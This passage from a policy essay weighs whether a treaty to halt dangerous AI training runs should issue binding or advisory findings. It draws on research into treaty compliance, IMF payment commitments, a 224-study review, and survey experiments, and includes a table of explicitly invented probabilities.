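States may keep their promises because they are legally bound, or because they promise only what they would have done anyway. Suppose 40 states could host a dangerous training run, and 30 of them would stop it on advice alone. Only those 30 join a binding treaty. All of them stop when the treaty body tells them to, and the other ten carry on. Compliance is 100%, and members behave far better than non-members, but all 30 would have stopped without the treaty's binding force.

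Now suppose five of the reluctant states also join, and three of them stop only because they are bound. Compliance falls to 33 out of 35, or 94%, even though the treaty has now stopped three runs. The compliance rates for court rulings in an earlier section have the same weakness.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that loses its rehearsals can still play cleanly if it switches from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. They proposed measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. By that standard, some famous agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, and most of the early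 cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified.

Downs and colleagues also modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. In their example, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, and the threat of a permanent one can deter cheating on a cut of at most about 37%. If AI training works like this, enforcing a halt on a developer's most valuable model would take a much stronger threat than enforcing a duty to report test results.

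Some agreements fit the theory poorly. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles was deep but had no enforcement provisions. They doubted that it was a fair test, because the Soviet system that had built the missiles was about to disappear.

### The case for managing breaches

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known critics of the emphasis on punishment, thought that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administration, or economic and social changes that a government can't control. They considered sanctions costly and of doubtful legitimacy, because only major powers can impose them alone. They argued that a treaty body should instead treat a breach as a shared problem, settle what the text means, help the government comply, and make conduct visible enough that cheating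 isn't worthwhile.

Much of this applies to AI. States can honestly disagree about a trigger as vague as "worrisome" capabilities, and a minister with no legal power over data centres needs a statute more than a threat. The approach helps less with a government that understands its duty but prefers to finish training the model. Downs and colleagues gave the example of the naval limits that the great powers agreed in Washington in 1922. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, a problem that legal advice would not have solved. *Beyond Pledge and Review*, a study of how the Paris Agreement on climate reviews its members' progress, found from experience elsewhere that reviews alone give states little incentive to change policy significantly.

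### The dispute over IMF commitments

One treaty commitment nearly isolates the effect of legal force on states' behaviour. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can commit themselves under Article VIII of its founding treaty not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. They cannot formally withdraw the commitment, and the IMF does not directly reward them for making it. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that the commitment made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

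von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States under the commitment restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, against 76% for the others. But most of the change came early. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. This is what one would expect if the IMF encouraged countries to sign once they were ready. After adjusting for unmeasured differences between countries, such as their governments' commitment to open markets, von Stein concluded that the legal duty itself had little power to constrain.

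Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their commitments when conditions change. The treaty may also be why a government removes restrictions before signing. They put von Stein's estimate at 13 points, about half of Simmons's, but found that selection explained only about four points of the difference. The rest came from other modelling choices, such as how to treat the time since a country's last restriction. They also showed that von Stein's method could not give reliable estimates even with unlimited data. When they compared signatories only with similar non-signatories, the effect was again close to Simmons's figure.

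Simmons and Hopkins made the stronger statistical argument, though comparing similar states can't rule out unmeasured differences between them. The evidence suggests that a binding commitment can change conduct somewhat when investors are watching and the sacrifice is moderate. Investors quickly notice when a country blocks payments, but a forbidden training run is much harder to detect.

An AI treaty could usefully screen governments even if it changed nobody's conduct. If only governments that are able and willing to stop a training run would sign, rivals could infer from a signature that the government is both.

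### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of treaty effects in 2022, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Hoffman's account on the website Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable benefit overall.

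The team also compared treaty features that negotiators can choose. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed promise of making treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues over the Chayeses, although the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, planned to count "naming and shaming" as enforcement too.

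The studies also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force, when the duties begin to bind. Poirier and Hoffman suggested that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do.

The review has serious limits as a guide to an AI halt. It compared treaties only with one another, so it cannot show what a recommendation would have achieved in a treaty's place. The selection problem also remains, because states may accept sanctions mainly where they expect to comply. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the review converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not its size. A very precise study of a tiny effect can thus score highly. Many of the studies also measured whether life improved, whereas a halt has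 the narrower aim of ending a particular activity on time.

### Experiments on activists and voters

Survey experiments can vary a commitment's legal form while holding the respondents' circumstances constant, which historical comparisons cannot do. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law*, surveyed 243 professional campaigners with an average of 12 years' experience. Campaigners on both human rights and the environment considered binding law more useful in lawsuits. For other tactics, such as shaming governments, the human rights group thought the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked as well as a binding treaty, while the environmental group rated the non-binding Rio Declaration well below the climate treaty. These are campaigners' beliefs rather than measured effects, but they suggest that a non-binding text can gain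 authority with age, and a new AI agency's advice would not have had decades to do so.

Voters seem to care about more than whether a rule is legally binding. In an experiment on attitudes to torture, binding status made little difference, while precise wording and enforcement by outsiders mattered more. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) found that Americans were much more willing to support limits on emissions if their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though each country sets its own non-binding target. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz) found that foreign criticism also increased support for honouring the agreement. So an advisory finding could strengthen domestic pressure on an American president to stop a training run. But survey respondents give up nothing when they express support, and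 public opinion would have less influence in China or over a model that the public had never heard of.

### Fewer members, narrower triggers and missing findings

If legal force adds something, states have more reason to avoid it. A government worried about binding findings can stay out of the treaty or negotiate a trigger so narrow that its own developers will never meet it. For example, the trigger might change from "a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon" to "a model that has guided an amateur in producing a listed pathogen", which nobody could establish before the disaster. Poirier and Hoffman reported weaker effects for treaties negotiated in larger forums, perhaps because the need for consensus among many governments weakens the text. For AI, a small treaty that included the United States and China could be worth more than a weaker one with 150 members.

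A government can also press the body not to make the finding. US officials have avoided making findings of their own when those findings could carry consequences. American law cuts off most aid to a government that takes power in a military coup. When Egypt's army removed the elected president in July 2013, the Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether there had been a coup, so it never did. During the Rwandan genocide in 1994, a Pentagon paper warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to act, and officials avoided the word for weeks. Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell called the killings in Darfur genocide, after lawyers had advised that this would have no immediate legal consequences for the United States.

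In those cases a government was making findings about its own obligations, so an independent agency might be braver. But its experts would also depend on governments for money and access. The International Court of Justice seems to have become more cautious after its interim orders became binding, even though its judges are far better protected than most technical experts. Officials also face pressure when their findings are only advisory. In 2014, WHO officials delayed declaring an Ebola emergency, which would lead only to recommendations, partly because they feared angering the affected countries.

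Invented figures show how these effects combine. Each line gives the chance of that step if the previous ones have happened.

| Step | Binding finding | Advisory finding |
|---|---|---|
| The host state joins the treaty | 30% | 90% |
| The body makes the finding in time | 60% | 90% |
| The host state stops the run | 80% | 20% |
| All three happen | 14% | 16% |

On these assumptions, advisory findings stop slightly more training runs, although a host state is four times as likely to obey a binding finding. If the body were as willing to make a binding finding as an advisory one, the binding treaty would succeed 22% of the time. Protecting the body from pressure can therefore matter as much as the legal wording. Negotiators could require the body to publish its test results before any vote and to answer yes or no by a fixed date. A government could still lobby for a "no", but it could no longer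 hope that the body would give no answer, which is easier to obtain and harder to criticise.

### What advice cannot promise a rival

The table treats each host state's decision as independent of what its rivals do. That assumption is roughly right for biological weapons but badly wrong for a model that can carry out AI research. Suppose the body makes findings against an American and a Chinese model on the same day. If each country has a 20% chance of following advice, and their decisions are independent, both runs stop 4% of the time. If the findings are binding and each country has an 80% chance of complying, both stop 64% of the time. The gap could be wider in practice, because a government that expects its rival to continue has little reason to follow the advice itself.

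If the finding is only advice, a rival state is free to keep training, or to stop and later resume. A binding duty makes either choice a breach, and by Simmons and Hopkins's reasoning, the rival government would have staked its reputation on complying. The duty also gives a state that stopped a lawful way out, because Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets each of the other parties suspend the treaty for itself when a serious breach radically changes every party's position. A president could therefore agree to stop an American training run knowing that the country would not have to keep to the treaty alone after such a breach.

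A binding duty would still need inspections to reassure a rival, and inspections could in principle accompany an advisory finding too. Rivals have sometimes restrained themselves without any legal duty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no inspections. Both sides carried out much of what they had promised, though American officials later accused Russia of not fulfilling all its pledges. But these weapons had lost most of their purpose as the Cold War ended, so giving them up was much easier than halting a frontier model would be.
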